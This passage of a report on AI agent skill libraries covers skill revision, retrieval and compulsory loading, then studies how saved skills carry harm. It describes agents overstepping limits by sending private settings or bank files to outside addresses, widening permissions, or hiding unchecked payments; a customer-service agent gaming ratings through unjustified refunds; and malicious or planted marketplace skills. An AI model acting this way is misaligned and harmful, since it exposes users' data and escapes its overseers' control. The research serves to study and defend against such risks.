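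Tan and colleagues found the largest gains from revising the skill. After a failed run, their system labels each instruction in the skill by whether the agent followed it, failed to follow it, or never met the situation it covers. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly marks an invoice as paid. If it followed the 5-euro rule for bank fees, the rule may be wrong. If it ignored the rule, the wording may need to be clearer. If there were no foreign payments that month, the rule remains untested. A second agent uses these labels to find the cause and revise the skill, and then a fresh agent attempts the task.

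With their original, untested skills, GPT-5.5 solved 90 of the 207 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 90 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 71. With up to five revisions to those skills, they solved 143, 146 and 134.

Those totals overstate the method's benefit, because each revision gives the agent another try and the process stops at the first success. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks in its first run and 59 with revision. When Tan and colleagues ran the untested skills five more times, it solved 48 at least once. More than half of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from extra attempts.

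They also made a fairer comparison, using the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first. They stopped revising the skills and ran each final version three more times. The agent solved an average of 22 tasks per run with the revised skills, 17 with skills revised without the line-by-line labels, and 7 with the originals. The revised skills also helped other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 17 with them and DeepSeek solved 18, while each had solved 9 with its own untested skills.

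Revision therefore made the skills better, and the gain was not just luck. But the system had the benchmark's own tests, which reliably showed when a run had failed. For the invoices, the bookkeeper would have to identify failed runs. Tan and colleagues also revised and scored each skill on the same task, so a revised skill might contain fixes that work only on that task.

### Using learned skills on new tasks

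*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that point. It also provides the most serious evidence against having agents write skills at all, because most of the skills it tested came from real attempts with feedback.

SkillEvolBench has 30 groups of six related tasks. An agent practises on three tasks from each group. After an attempt, a separate model call receives a summary of the run and the test results, and can write a skill, revise one or leave the skill library unchanged. The harness then freezes the library, and the agent attempts the other three tasks, which are harder. In one, the familiar procedure is an unstated part of a broader request, as matching invoices is part of "close the books for April". Another includes a tempting shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and the last requires the agent to combine several skills.

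Lei and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows the average change in success on the harder tasks, compared with having no skills. The figure for raw records is calculated from their reported averages.

| What the agent could use | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Skills written before any attempt | −2.56 |
| Skills written after the first attempt, revised only after failures | −2.56 |
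| Skills updated after every practice attempt | +0.44 |
| Fixed curated skills | −2.44 |
| Curated skills, updated after every practice attempt | +0.78 |
| Raw records of the practice attempts | About +3 |

All of these effects are small. Each model faced 90 of the harder tasks, so a change of 2.56 points amounts to two or three tasks. The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Skills written in advance raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 4.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 11.1. The poor results for curated skills don't contradict SkillsBench, because Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in their curated skills to see whether agents would fill them.

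The learned skills worked better when the agents repeated the practice tasks. With skills revised only after failures, average success on those tasks rose by 4 points, even though it fell on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10 points on the repeated tasks and lost 5.6 on the new ones. Matching invoices each month falls between repeating a task and doing a new one, because the job stays the same but the data changes. The results for new tasks therefore probably understate how well such a narrow skill would work. They apply more directly to the CNCF mandate, under which lessons from one session should help with whatever task comes next.

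Raw records did better than skills on both sets of tasks. They raised success on the repeated tasks by about 8 points, twice the gain from learned skills. Lei and colleagues think that agents drop details when they condense a run into a skill, and that some of those details matter later. Guan and colleagues found that leaving earlier tasks in the model's context worked as well as a skill library. Records take up more space than a short procedure, but a harness that keeps them can retrieve details that the skill left out.

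Lei and colleagues also tested making part of the capture compulsory. The model that updated the library could normally choose whether to add a script, template or reference file, but in this variant every update had to include at least one. The libraries grew, but the average score on the harder tasks fell from 0.44 points above the score without skills to 1.11 points below it. Gemini 3 Flash, which ended up with one of the largest libraries, fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. Most models did not improve, though a few did, including Opus 4.6, which rose from 37.8% to 40.0%.

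## Do agents find and follow the skills they have?

Agents often fail to find or follow the skills they have. In tests, strong models left relevant skills unopened even when only a handful were available, and when they did open one, they carried out less than two thirds of the steps specific to it. Both failures reduce the benefit of any capture rule, and a skill that no later session opens has no benefit.

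### From forced loading to open search

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 84 SkillsBench tasks and, in stages, made the curated skills harder to find. They also collected 34,198 public skills for agents to search. Each agent tried each task three times in every setting. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
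|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, free to choose which to load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones, five in total | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found by searching a library that included the curated ones | 40.1% |
| Five skills it found by searching a library without them | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The curated skills added 20 points when Claude had to load them, but less than 5 when it had to find them. Most of that loss had already appeared when Claude could choose which skills to open but didn't have to search for them. It opened every curated skill in only 49% of those runs, and in 31% once distractors were added. Liu and colleagues had picked distractors that looked relevant to the task, as a "reconcile-payments" skill might if the task were matching invoices. But Qwen3.5, one of two other models they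 tested, scored slightly higher with distractors (33.7%) than without them (31.6%).

When an agent has to search for skills, it may also fail to find the right one. Claude did best when it could try several queries with a search that combined keywords and embeddings. On average, the top five results then included 65.5% of a task's curated skills, compared with 47.0% for a single embedding search and 26.6% for repeated keyword searches. Keyword search fails when the user and the skill's author use different words.

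When the library held no purpose-written skill, Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8%, down from 21.8% without skills, and Qwen3.5 scored 19.7%, down from 20.5%. Liu and colleagues think unhelpful instructions misled the two models. They may be right, but the drops amount to about five runs and two runs out of 252 for each model, so they could be chance. Claude's 3-point gain is also small, and Claude opened a skill in only 16% of those runs.

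Adding the curated skills to the searchable library raised Kimi's score by 13.7 points, Qwen's by 7.0 and Claude's by 1.7. This gives some support to capturing skills for one's own recurring work instead of relying on public ones. But human experts wrote these skills, and the ones that agents write for themselves are usually worse.

Some agents recovered part of the loss by adapting the skills they found. Each agent first tried the task with the retrieved skills and judged its own result, without access to the benchmark's tests. It then wrote new skills from the parts it thought had helped and used them in the scored attempt. Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful.

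With no curated skills in the library, Claude scored 37.9% after adaptation, slightly lower than before it. The practice attempt alone doesn't explain Claude's 8-point gain, so adaptation also needed good skills to work from. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with adapted ones. Adaptation requires a full extra attempt at each task. Improving the retrieved skills without reference to the task raised Claude's SkillsBench score less, from 40.1% to 42.0%.

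### Compulsory use

Superpowers requires agents to load any skill that might apply, and the forced-loading results are the closest available test of rules like this. Forcing agents to load skills, rather than letting them choose, raised Claude's score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 9.6, but lowered Kimi's by 0.4. When free to choose, Kimi already opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, so the instruction had less room to increase Kimi's skill use.

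This was also a favourable test, because every skill the agents had to load was relevant. Under a 1% threshold, an agent would have to open most of the distractors too, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. An agent also needs to recognise when no skill applies, and *SkillCoach* (2026) includes such cases in its tests of skill selection. A rule that treats almost any resemblance as a reason to load a skill discourages agents from concluding that none applies.

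Compulsory loading can't make an agent follow what it has loaded. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, measured the two separately, using 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. Eight models attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. Each run received a score of

g(0.7C + 0.3B),

where g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't, C is the share of the skill's required steps that it carried out, and B is the share of its prohibitions that it respected. Both shares give more weight to some items than others.

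GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best average score, 0.613 out of 1. It opened the skill in 97% of runs but carried out only about 63% of the required steps, and no model did better than 64%. Compliance with a whole skill would probably be higher, because Han and colleagues excluded steps that a strong model took without seeing the skill. In the invoice skill, for example, they would probably have excluded the step of matching equal amounts but kept the 5-euro limit for bank fees.

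A compulsory-use rule should help most when an agent's main problem is failing to open the skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in only 32% of its runs in Claude Code, but when it did, it followed the steps nearly as well as the leading models. In Codex it opened the skill in 65% of runs. GPT-5.5 opened the skill almost every time in both harnesses but carried out only 49% of the steps in Codex, so requiring it to open the skill would barely help.

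### Why SkillsBench found less of a problem

Li and colleagues concluded from SkillsBench that discovery is usually not the bottleneck. But discovery was easier in their tests because each task came with its own small set of curated skills, so agents had nothing to search. The researchers also counted discovery as successful if the agent opened at least one of those skills, even if it ignored the others.

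By that measure, the 18 pairs of model and harness found their skills in 46% to 99% of runs, with a median of about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did so in 68% of runs, close to the 62% that Liu and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Liu and colleagues added distractors and a search.

Even with a small set of skills, some agents passed far fewer tasks when they didn't open one. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 54% of its runs and passed 69% of those. It passed about 34% of the others, the same as its pass rate when it had no skills available. In Google's harness, Gemini CLI, it opened a skill in 90% of runs, and its overall pass rate was 60.8%, compared with 52.8% in OpenHands. These runs covered different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that failing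 to find skills limited Gemini's performance in OpenHands.

### Retrieval accuracy and library size

The more skills an agent has, the harder it is to choose the right one. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports the results of a controlled test, Single-Agent-Skills, in which the agent chose from a flat list of skills:

| Skills in the list | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 16 to 32 | About 96–98% |
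| 64 | 92% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 64% |

Grouping the skills into a hierarchy or adding instructions that distinguish similar ones delays the drop. According to the survey, no study has shown that any method removes it in general.

Larger libraries need a search engine, and its accuracy also falls as the library grows. *SkillGATE* (2026) compares ways of ranking skills in libraries of 1,000 to 26,262 skills. Every method ranked the right skill first less often as the library grew. The rate fell by 10.4 percentage points for ranking by similarity, 15.6 for searching a graph of related skills, and 37.9 for working down a tree of categories, where a wrong choice near the top is hard to undo. Combining the tree and the graph produced the smallest drop.

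A graph of related skills may not help agents find skills in an ordinary company. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a working library of 690 skills across five departments and reports that such a graph did not improve retrieval.

The evidence is also mixed on whether to search the full text of skills or only their names and descriptions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites a study of SkillRouter, a retrieval system for libraries of about 80,000 skills, in which descriptions alone lost too much detail. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding the full text raised the share of curated skills in the top five results by only 2 percentage points, perhaps because the agent could already refine its queries.

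### Remedies for large libraries

#### Joint retrieval and use

Researchers call the usual arrangement skill-augmented generation. Let L be the library, q the task, R the retriever and M the model. The retriever compares the task with the skills' names and descriptions and returns a small set K, whose full text the model then uses to produce an answer:

K = R(q, names and descriptions in L)

answer = M(q, K)

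Developers usually build the skill retriever and the model that answers separately, so the retriever's rankings can improve without the answers improving. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to handle both parts. The model describes the skill it needs, a search engine returns the closest match, and the model continues with that skill in its context. It can also answer without a skill. The model learned first from a stronger model's examples, then from a reward for each correct answer.

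After joint training, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 44.8% to 60.5% on five sets of questions and coding problems. The untrained model reached 57.4% when given the correct skill each time. This doesn't prove that joint training is better than perfect retrieval, because the trained model had also practised on similar questions, and Luo and colleagues report no version trained without skills. On two coding sets that the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose by 6.4 and 1.2 points.

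The trained model correctly answered 182 questions that the original had got wrong, but missed 61 that the original had got right. The questions were short, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a longer job like a month's invoices.

#### Compressing overlapping skills

*SkillZip* (Xingyu Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overlap between skills. A skill for cleaning spreadsheets and one for making pivot tables may both include steps for reading a file, tidying its headers and checking the number of rows. If the harness retrieves both skills whole, it loads those steps twice. The shared steps also make the two skills look similar to the search engine.

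SkillZip splits each skill into sections, such as inputs, operations and checks, and records how they depend on each other. It replaces a recurring group of sections with one shared block only if the inputs, outputs and checks are compatible wherever the group occurs. For each task, it retrieves the sections needed and anything they depend on, and it can restore the original text if the shortened version isn't enough.

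SkillZip reduced the average text loaded per SkillsBench task from 6,716 tokens to 1,941. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, it scored an average of 33.3%, compared with 27.3% for SkillDAG, which retrieves whole skills from a graph. Most of the benefit seems to come from retrieving sections of skills, since SkillZip scored 31.0% without the shared blocks but only 27.9% when it had to treat each skill as a single unit. Ordinary text compression to the same length scored 25.5%, because it often dropped required steps and checks.

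SkillZip's advantage over SkillDAG grew with the size of the skill library. SkillZip ranked the right skill first in 78.3% of searches with 200 skills and 65.1% with 100,000, while SkillDAG's share fell from 72.1% to 41.8%. At the largest size, SkillDAG confused similar skills 48.2% of the time and SkillZip 12.4%, but SkillZip still put the wrong skill first in about a third of searches.

Compression also can't resolve conflicts between skills, such as different limits for bank fees in "match-invoices" and "reconcile-payments". When Tan and colleagues removed or replaced 40% of the recorded inputs, conditions and checks, the score dropped from 33.3% to 24.1%, so the method depends on reading each skill correctly.

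#### Adjusting how strongly a skill steers the agent

A harness can also show the agent less of a skill. *SKILLALIGN* (Ren, Kang and Zhang, 2026) compared the full text with a short hint, a compressed summary of what the skill does and when it might not fit, and an ordered workflow. A hint leaves the agent freer to depart from the skill than full instructions do.

Their tests used a library of 1,000 skills. The table shows MiniMax-M2.7's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of 140 simulated household tasks that the agent carries out through text. The model solved 50.7% of the tasks without any skills.

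| Form shown | All 1,000 skills | Five most similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 47.9% | 73.6% |
| Hint | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Compressed summary | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| Workflow | 61.4% | 64.3% |

Agents did worse when shown every skill in full than when shown none. The full text came to about 900,000 tokens, and Ren and colleagues caution that some of it may have been cut off or rejected, so distraction may not be the only cause. Narrowing the selection to five skills helped much more than choosing whether to show them in full or as hints, though the hints for all five took up only about 80 tokens.

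On SkillsBench, the same model scored 17.2% with no skills and 18.1%, its best result, with compressed summaries of eight retrieved skills. With hints, it scored only 15.6%. Technical work probably needs details that a hint leaves out.

No single form was best for every task, so Ren and colleagues trained a small model to choose one. On ALFWorld it reached 78.6%, compared with 75.0% for hints alone. Choosing the best form for each task in hindsight would have given 92.9%, but that is too optimistic a target because it takes the best of several attempts and so includes some luck.

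Shortening a skill can also remove information that the task needs. When people checked samples of shortened skills, they found this problem in 3% to 7% of them. A shortened invoice skill, for example, could leave out the rule against marking an invoice as paid based on a guess.

### Adding a skill for every recurring task

Requiring agents to add skills makes it harder for them to select the right one from the library. A team that saved one skill each working day would have about 250 within a year, close to the library size at which agents choosing from a flat list picked the right skill only 64% of the time. The extra processing needed to search a larger library is a version of PRODIGY's utility problem, but here the agent can also follow the wrong procedure.

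Missed skills also raise the number of runs needed to repay the cost of capture. If the agent opens the skill in a share s of the runs where it applies, the break-even condition becomes

ns[(c₀ − c₁) + V(p₁ − p₀)] > F.

The invoice skill cost $8 and saved $0.80 per use, so it would break even after 10 runs if the agent opened it every time. Claude opened any curated skill only 62% of the time when free to choose, and 44% of the time when it had to search. At those rates, the invoice skill would break even after about 16 and 23 runs, respectively. For a monthly job, needing 23 runs instead of 10 would delay breaking even by more than a year.

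This problem is easiest to avoid for work that recurs on a schedule. The monthly job can name the invoice skill, and the harness can load it without searching. Forced loading of a single relevant skill is the form of compulsory use with the best support in Liu and colleagues' results. It doesn't help with a request such as "close the books", where the agent still has to work out which skills apply.

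For those requests, the size of the library and the overlap between its skills matter more than whether the agent saved a skill. Updating an existing skill rather than creating another, which the CNCF mandate favors, is therefore sensible. So is checking for duplicates and testing whether typical requests reach the right skill, both of which are on Garry Tan's checklist. Each new skill can also draw requests away from older ones, so a team would need to rerun those checks on the whole library, not just the new skill.

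## How can a saved skill carry harm into later tasks?

A saved skill can cause harm when an agent writes an unsafe procedure into it, then retrieves and follows it in a later task that is harmless in itself. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this skill misevolution in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They found it in all four agents they tested, though mostly after deliberately giving the agents harmful tasks to learn from.

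### How a shortcut becomes standing practice

Suppose that on 31 March the invoice agent has six small payments it can't match, and the bookkeeper wants to close the books that evening. The bookkeeper tells the agent to mark them as settled, planning to check them by hand the next morning. This is a reasonable shortcut. The agent then adds the line "At month end, mark unmatched payments under 50 euros as settled" to the invoice skill, but leaves out the plan to check them.

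In April, the bookkeeper asks the agent to match the month's invoices, which gives it no reason to hesitate. The agent loads the skill, follows the new line and marks 11 small payments as settled, and nobody checks them. The bookkeeper's list is shorter than usual, which looks like progress. If somebody is taking small sums from the account, the skill now helps to hide it.

Mao and colleagues call the three steps the authoring, retrieval and execution gates, because harm has to pass through each one. The line does no harm if the agent doesn't save it, doesn't open the skill in April, or opens the skill but disregards the line. An agent that often overlooks its skills is therefore less useful but also less likely to repeat an old mistake. Capture rules make authoring more likely, and compulsory-use rules like the one in Superpowers make retrieval more likely.

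The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a saved procedure can carry outdated assumptions, copied permissions and overly broad rules of thumb into repeated use. The 50-euro line is too broad because it turns one evening's exception into a policy. If the bookkeeper had also lent the agent a login for that evening, a skill that kept using it would carry a copied permission.

A single success can start such a habit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of work by a customer-service agent that stored its past cases. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it received a high rating after refunding a customer who had no reasonable claim. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. This agent stored case records rather than written skills, but an agent would apply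 the same lesson more directly if it were written into a skill.

### Tools that agents write and reuse

Shao and colleagues also tested skills saved as programs, or "tools", which agents write during one task and reuse in others. They built 25 pairs of tasks, each involving a different kind of security weakness. The first task in a pair was ordinary, such as unpacking an archive file, and gave the agent a chance to write and save a program. The second was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive that somebody might have tampered with. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

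Across eight models, the agents were unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. With only 25 pairs, that gap is five cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge.

In 34.5% of cases, the saved program was flawed. In another 31%, the program was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the second task needed. Almost half of the unsafe outcomes therefore came from misusing a sound program, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting the program alone.

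In one of their examples, an agent gave a program a fixed list of personal details to remove from customer records, such as names and phone numbers, and later used the program on medical records. It left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The list may have been adequate for the original job, but the agent didn't reconsider it for the new one.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 11 newer models. Each agent wrote and saved a program, then faced a similar but more sensitive task. The harness offered it the three saved programs whose descriptions were closest to the task, and the agent decided whether to use one. The share of cases in which the agent reused a program and the result was unsafe ranged from 24% with GPT-5.2 to 56% with Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged about 43%.

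Both studies come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are safer, because Liu and colleagues counted a result only if the agent reused a saved program.

That definition also weakens their most striking comparison. They report that every model had a harm rate of 0% before it could save programs. But an agent without saved programs can't reuse one, so it would score 0% even if it wrote a dangerous new program each time. To show that reuse adds risk, researchers would have to compare saved programs with programs that the agent writes from scratch for the sensitive task.

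Telling agents to treat saved programs as potentially unsafe lowered the rate for Gemini 3 Pro from 56% to 16%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40%, and the rate for Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of three cases.

### Following a skill into a new session

Mao and colleagues designed their experiment so that only the skill library could carry anything from one task to the next. Every task began with a new conversation in a new, isolated environment, and the harness discarded every file outside the library afterwards.

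Mao and colleagues wrote 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, an agent did three harmful tasks, then three harmless ones on related subjects, and repeated this pattern twice more, for 18 tasks in all. A learning method updated the agent's library of saved skills after every three tasks. The agent then did the last three tasks, all harmless, in a new session with the finished library. The researchers had checked beforehand that an agent without saved skills could do the harmless tasks safely.

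Their formal definition compares the finished library, L, with the library before any learning, L₀. An episode shows skill misevolution if L contains an unsafe skill and, for at least one task q in the new session, the agent retrieves an unsafe skill and

Harm(q, L) > Harm(q, L₀),

where Harm is 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective and 0 if it doesn't. An AI judge rated each skill's content from 1 (safe) to 5 (an explicit unsafe policy), and Mao and colleagues counted anything rated 3 or higher as unsafe.

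The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Each used five learning methods, and Hermes Agent also used its built-in one, making 21 combinations. All 21 produced unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. A second AI judge found that 14 caused harm.

The count of 15 may be slightly too high, because it seems to include OpenClaw with a method called SkillClaw, which caused harm in one of its 75 new-session tasks, no more than OpenClaw did without learning. The average across all 21 combinations is more informative. Agents completed a harmful objective in 13.1% of new-session tasks, although every request in the new session was harmless.

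When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful learning tasks with harmless ones and changed nothing else, the average rate fell to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from what the agents had learned in the harmful tasks. The highest rate in this comparison was 5.3% (four of 75 tasks), for Hermes Agent's built-in learning. This is a small number, but it suggests that automatic capture can occasionally save something unsafe from ordinary work.

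One episode shows all three steps. A user asked Claude Code for a script that would automatically send a project's private settings to an address described as the team's, and asked it to make this the standard practice. The agent wrote the script whether or not it was learning from its tasks, but a learning method called AutoSkill also saved the procedure to the library. In the new session, the user asked only for the project's standard scripts. With AutoSkill, the agent retrieved the skill and wrote a script that sent the settings to an outside address, whereas without saved skills it wrote scripts that kept them on the machine.

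### Usefulness can hide the harm

In 15 of the 21 combinations, learning increased the share of harmless learning tasks that agents completed. In 17 of the 21, it increased the share of harmful tasks they completed. The same skill can cause both increases, because a procedure may contain both a method that works and a step that agents should not repeat.

The same Claude Code episode included a harmless setup task between the two sessions described above. Without saved skills, the agent wrote no files and failed the task. With AutoSkill, it completed the task but also added the machine's private settings to the data it sent, which the user hadn't asked it to do. Someone who checked only whether the setup worked would have preferred the agent with the unsafe skill.

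The overall results could mislead a company in the same way. AutoSkill was the most useful method for Codex, which completed 82.2% of the harmless learning tasks with it, but it also led to harm in 29.3% of new-session tasks. Of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, 12 completed more of the requested work there than the same agent did without learning. This is a serious problem for any capture rule that judges skills by pass rate, because an agent can pass the test and also cause harm.

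The feedback a learning method receives can also lead it to write harmful skills. EvoSkill, which learns from failed tasks, led to harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks on every agent. The experiment counted a harmful task as failed if the agent didn't complete the harmful objective, so EvoSkill could treat a refusal as a fault and write a skill to correct it. Two other methods, SkillsVote and SkillOpt, also received feedback that counted completing the harmful objective as success.

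A real user who wanted the harmful result might well give that kind of feedback. But a company whose staff marked such results as failures would give the opposite feedback, so EvoSkill's rates may be due more to the feedback it received than to learning from failure in general. SkillOpt caused no new-session harm on any agent, even though its feedback was no safer. It keeps a single document and makes at most four small edits after each block of tasks, which may have limited what it could carry over.

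### Three routes from a harmful task to a harmless one

Mao and colleagues built the episodes around three ways in which a skill can lose a distinction that matters for safety.

In eight episodes, the skill attaches a harmful procedure to a trusted label. A harmful task might use a name such as "monitoring" or "setup" for something that also exposes private data. The agent saves the procedure under that name, then retrieves it when somebody uses the name in its ordinary sense. For example, a dishonest user might teach the invoice agent that "month-end backup" means sending the bank file to an outside address. The bookkeeper could later trigger the transfer by asking for the usual backup.

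In another eight episodes, a permission extends beyond its original purpose. The harmful and harmless tasks need the same kind of automation, such as synchronising files or writing reports, but the harmful one collects more data, runs without supervision or sends its results to an unverified destination. The agent saves the wider access as the default. For example, an invoice agent once given access to every company account might write a skill that opens all of them each month, even though the monthly job needs only one.

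In the remaining nine episodes, the agent repeats a whole chain of steps when the new task needs only some of them. A harmful task might collect data, process it and send it elsewhere, and the skill stores these steps as a single procedure. When a later user wants only a local report, the agent also sends the data. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper might ask for a summary of unpaid invoices and not realise that the agent has also sent it to someone outside the company.

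These routes are all avoidable. A skill can specify what a label means, which data the task needs and where the results may go. If those limits survive each update, the agent can still reuse the helpful part of the procedure. But learning methods are designed to generalise, and a limit can look like a detail of the original task. In most combinations, the unsafe skills also scored close to 4 out of 5 for stealth, where 4 means a skill would look legitimate to anyone except a security-focused reviewer. Mao and colleagues therefore built SafeEvolve, which checks skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them.

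### How much the results depend on the setup

Every agent in the experiment used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which also wrote the skills. Even without learning, these agents completed between 44% and 65% of the harmful tasks. A model that refused more of them would have fewer harmful procedures to save. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in four different harnesses, but not how common it would be with other models.

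The harmful tasks were also included deliberately and made up half of the tasks from which the agents learned. Mao and colleagues used an automated search to find patterns that produced unsafe skills, and kept only those that did so consistently in repeated tests. The 13.1% average therefore does not show how often skills cause harm in an ordinary office.

Fewer harmful tasks can still lead to harm in the new session. Mao and colleagues tested two of the combinations after different numbers of harmful tasks, and the table shows how often each then caused harm.

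| Harmful tasks done | Claude Code with AutoSkill | Hermes Agent with built-in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 40.0% |
| 6 | 30.7% | 37.3% |
| 9 | 34.7% | 48.0% |

The largest rise came after the first three harmful tasks. Later ones added less, perhaps because the library already held the unsafe procedure. When all the harmful tasks came early in an episode, agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 19.8% when those tasks came late, because an early mistake can affect more of the tasks that follow. Mixing harmless tasks with harmful ones in the same update did little to reduce the harm.

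But the top row of the table fits poorly with the main experiment, where agents without learning had harm rates near zero. The two combinations caused harm in an average of 16% of new-session tasks before they had learned anything. The harm rate for Claude Code with AutoSkill also differs, at 34.7% after nine harmful tasks in the table and 16% in the main experiment. The rise after the first harmful tasks is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

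AI judges scored all of these results. To check the judges, three people labelled 450 runs and about 100 skills without seeing the judges' answers. The main judge of harm, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of the human labels in 93.3% of runs, and the second judge, Grok 4.5, in 93.6%. The people agreed with one another about as often. This is good support for the large differences, such as 13.1% against 1.5%, but differences of one or two tasks in 75 remain uncertain because Gemini wrongly marked 12 of the 450 runs as harmful and missed 18 that were.

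The three steps also don't explain every harmful result. With EvoSkill on OpenClaw, agents caused harm in 28% of new-session tasks but retrieved a skill rated unsafe in only 25.3% of them, so at least two of the harmful runs involved no skill rated unsafe. The judge may have failed to recognize an unsafe skill, or the model may have caused the harm independently of the library.

The learning methods saved skills automatically after the agent had done some work. This evidence is therefore most relevant to rules that require capture at that point, especially when nobody reads the file, as in Hermes Agent's default setting. Under Garry Tan's rule, the user approves the output, which would catch a visible mistake but could miss an extra transfer of data. The experiment didn't test skills written before a first attempt. Such a skill can't preserve a bad habit from the agent's own run, but it can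 still copy an unsafe instruction from the user's request.

### When the skill is harmless but the request is not

The low harm rate after harmless learning applies only to harmless requests. Other experiments have found that ordinary skills can make agents more willing or able to carry out harmful requests.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. With workflows saved by Agent Workflow Memory, one of the two learning systems tested, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

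Using the other system, ReasoningBank, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with general instructions of the same length. The rates stayed close to where they had started, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the change. They concluded that the experience mainly showed the agents how to complete tasks and included few examples of when to stop. Including past refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse more harmless requests.

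*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without harmless skills, using 316 pairs of related harmless and harmful requests. With the skills, accuracy on the harmless requests rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and so did the share of harmful requests on which an agent took at least one unsafe action.

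Skills written by experts had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 8.7 points and unsafe actions by 12.7 points. So having an expert write the skill doesn't prevent this problem. An expert's sound procedure for changing a supplier's bank details will also help the agent act on a fraudulent request to redirect payments to Brightwater.

The effect depended on whether the skill fitted the request. Agents given matching skills took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests, compared with 43.4% for agents given randomly chosen skills and about 43% for agents given none. Better retrieval can therefore increase both usefulness and this kind of harm. Revising the skills for 100 rounds, based only on harmless tasks, raised accuracy by a further 9.6 points and unsafe actions by 4.9 points.

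With one model, Qwen3-30B, Zhang and colleagues also replaced each skill with the record of the harmless run it came from. Unsafe actions were 5.9 to 16 points less common with the records. Lei and colleagues found that raw records helped agents more than learned skills on new tasks, so condensing experience into instructions can make it less safe as well as less useful. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference in safety came from the skills' wording, length or more general form.

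These tests used fairly small models, and stronger ones might refuse more often. But the results show why a skill library built from harmless tasks may not be safe for every request. The risk matters most when an agent takes instructions from people outside the company or reads emails that may contain such instructions.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

An agent can also acquire a harmful skill that somebody else has written. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported in February that the security company Koi had examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Most posed as useful tools and led users to install software that stole their data. Anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub could upload a skill.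 ClawHub later introduced automatic scanning, which its founder described as only one layer of protection, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although downloads don't show how many people were harmed.

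Malicious skills can also spread through capture. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack called EVOMAL, in which an agent imitates a planted skill when writing one of its own. The new skill has a different name, enters the library as the agent's own work, and is available for later tasks. Deleting the original wouldn't remove the copy, so a company would also need to know which skills its agents had imitated.

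## Can people and automatic checks review skills well enough?

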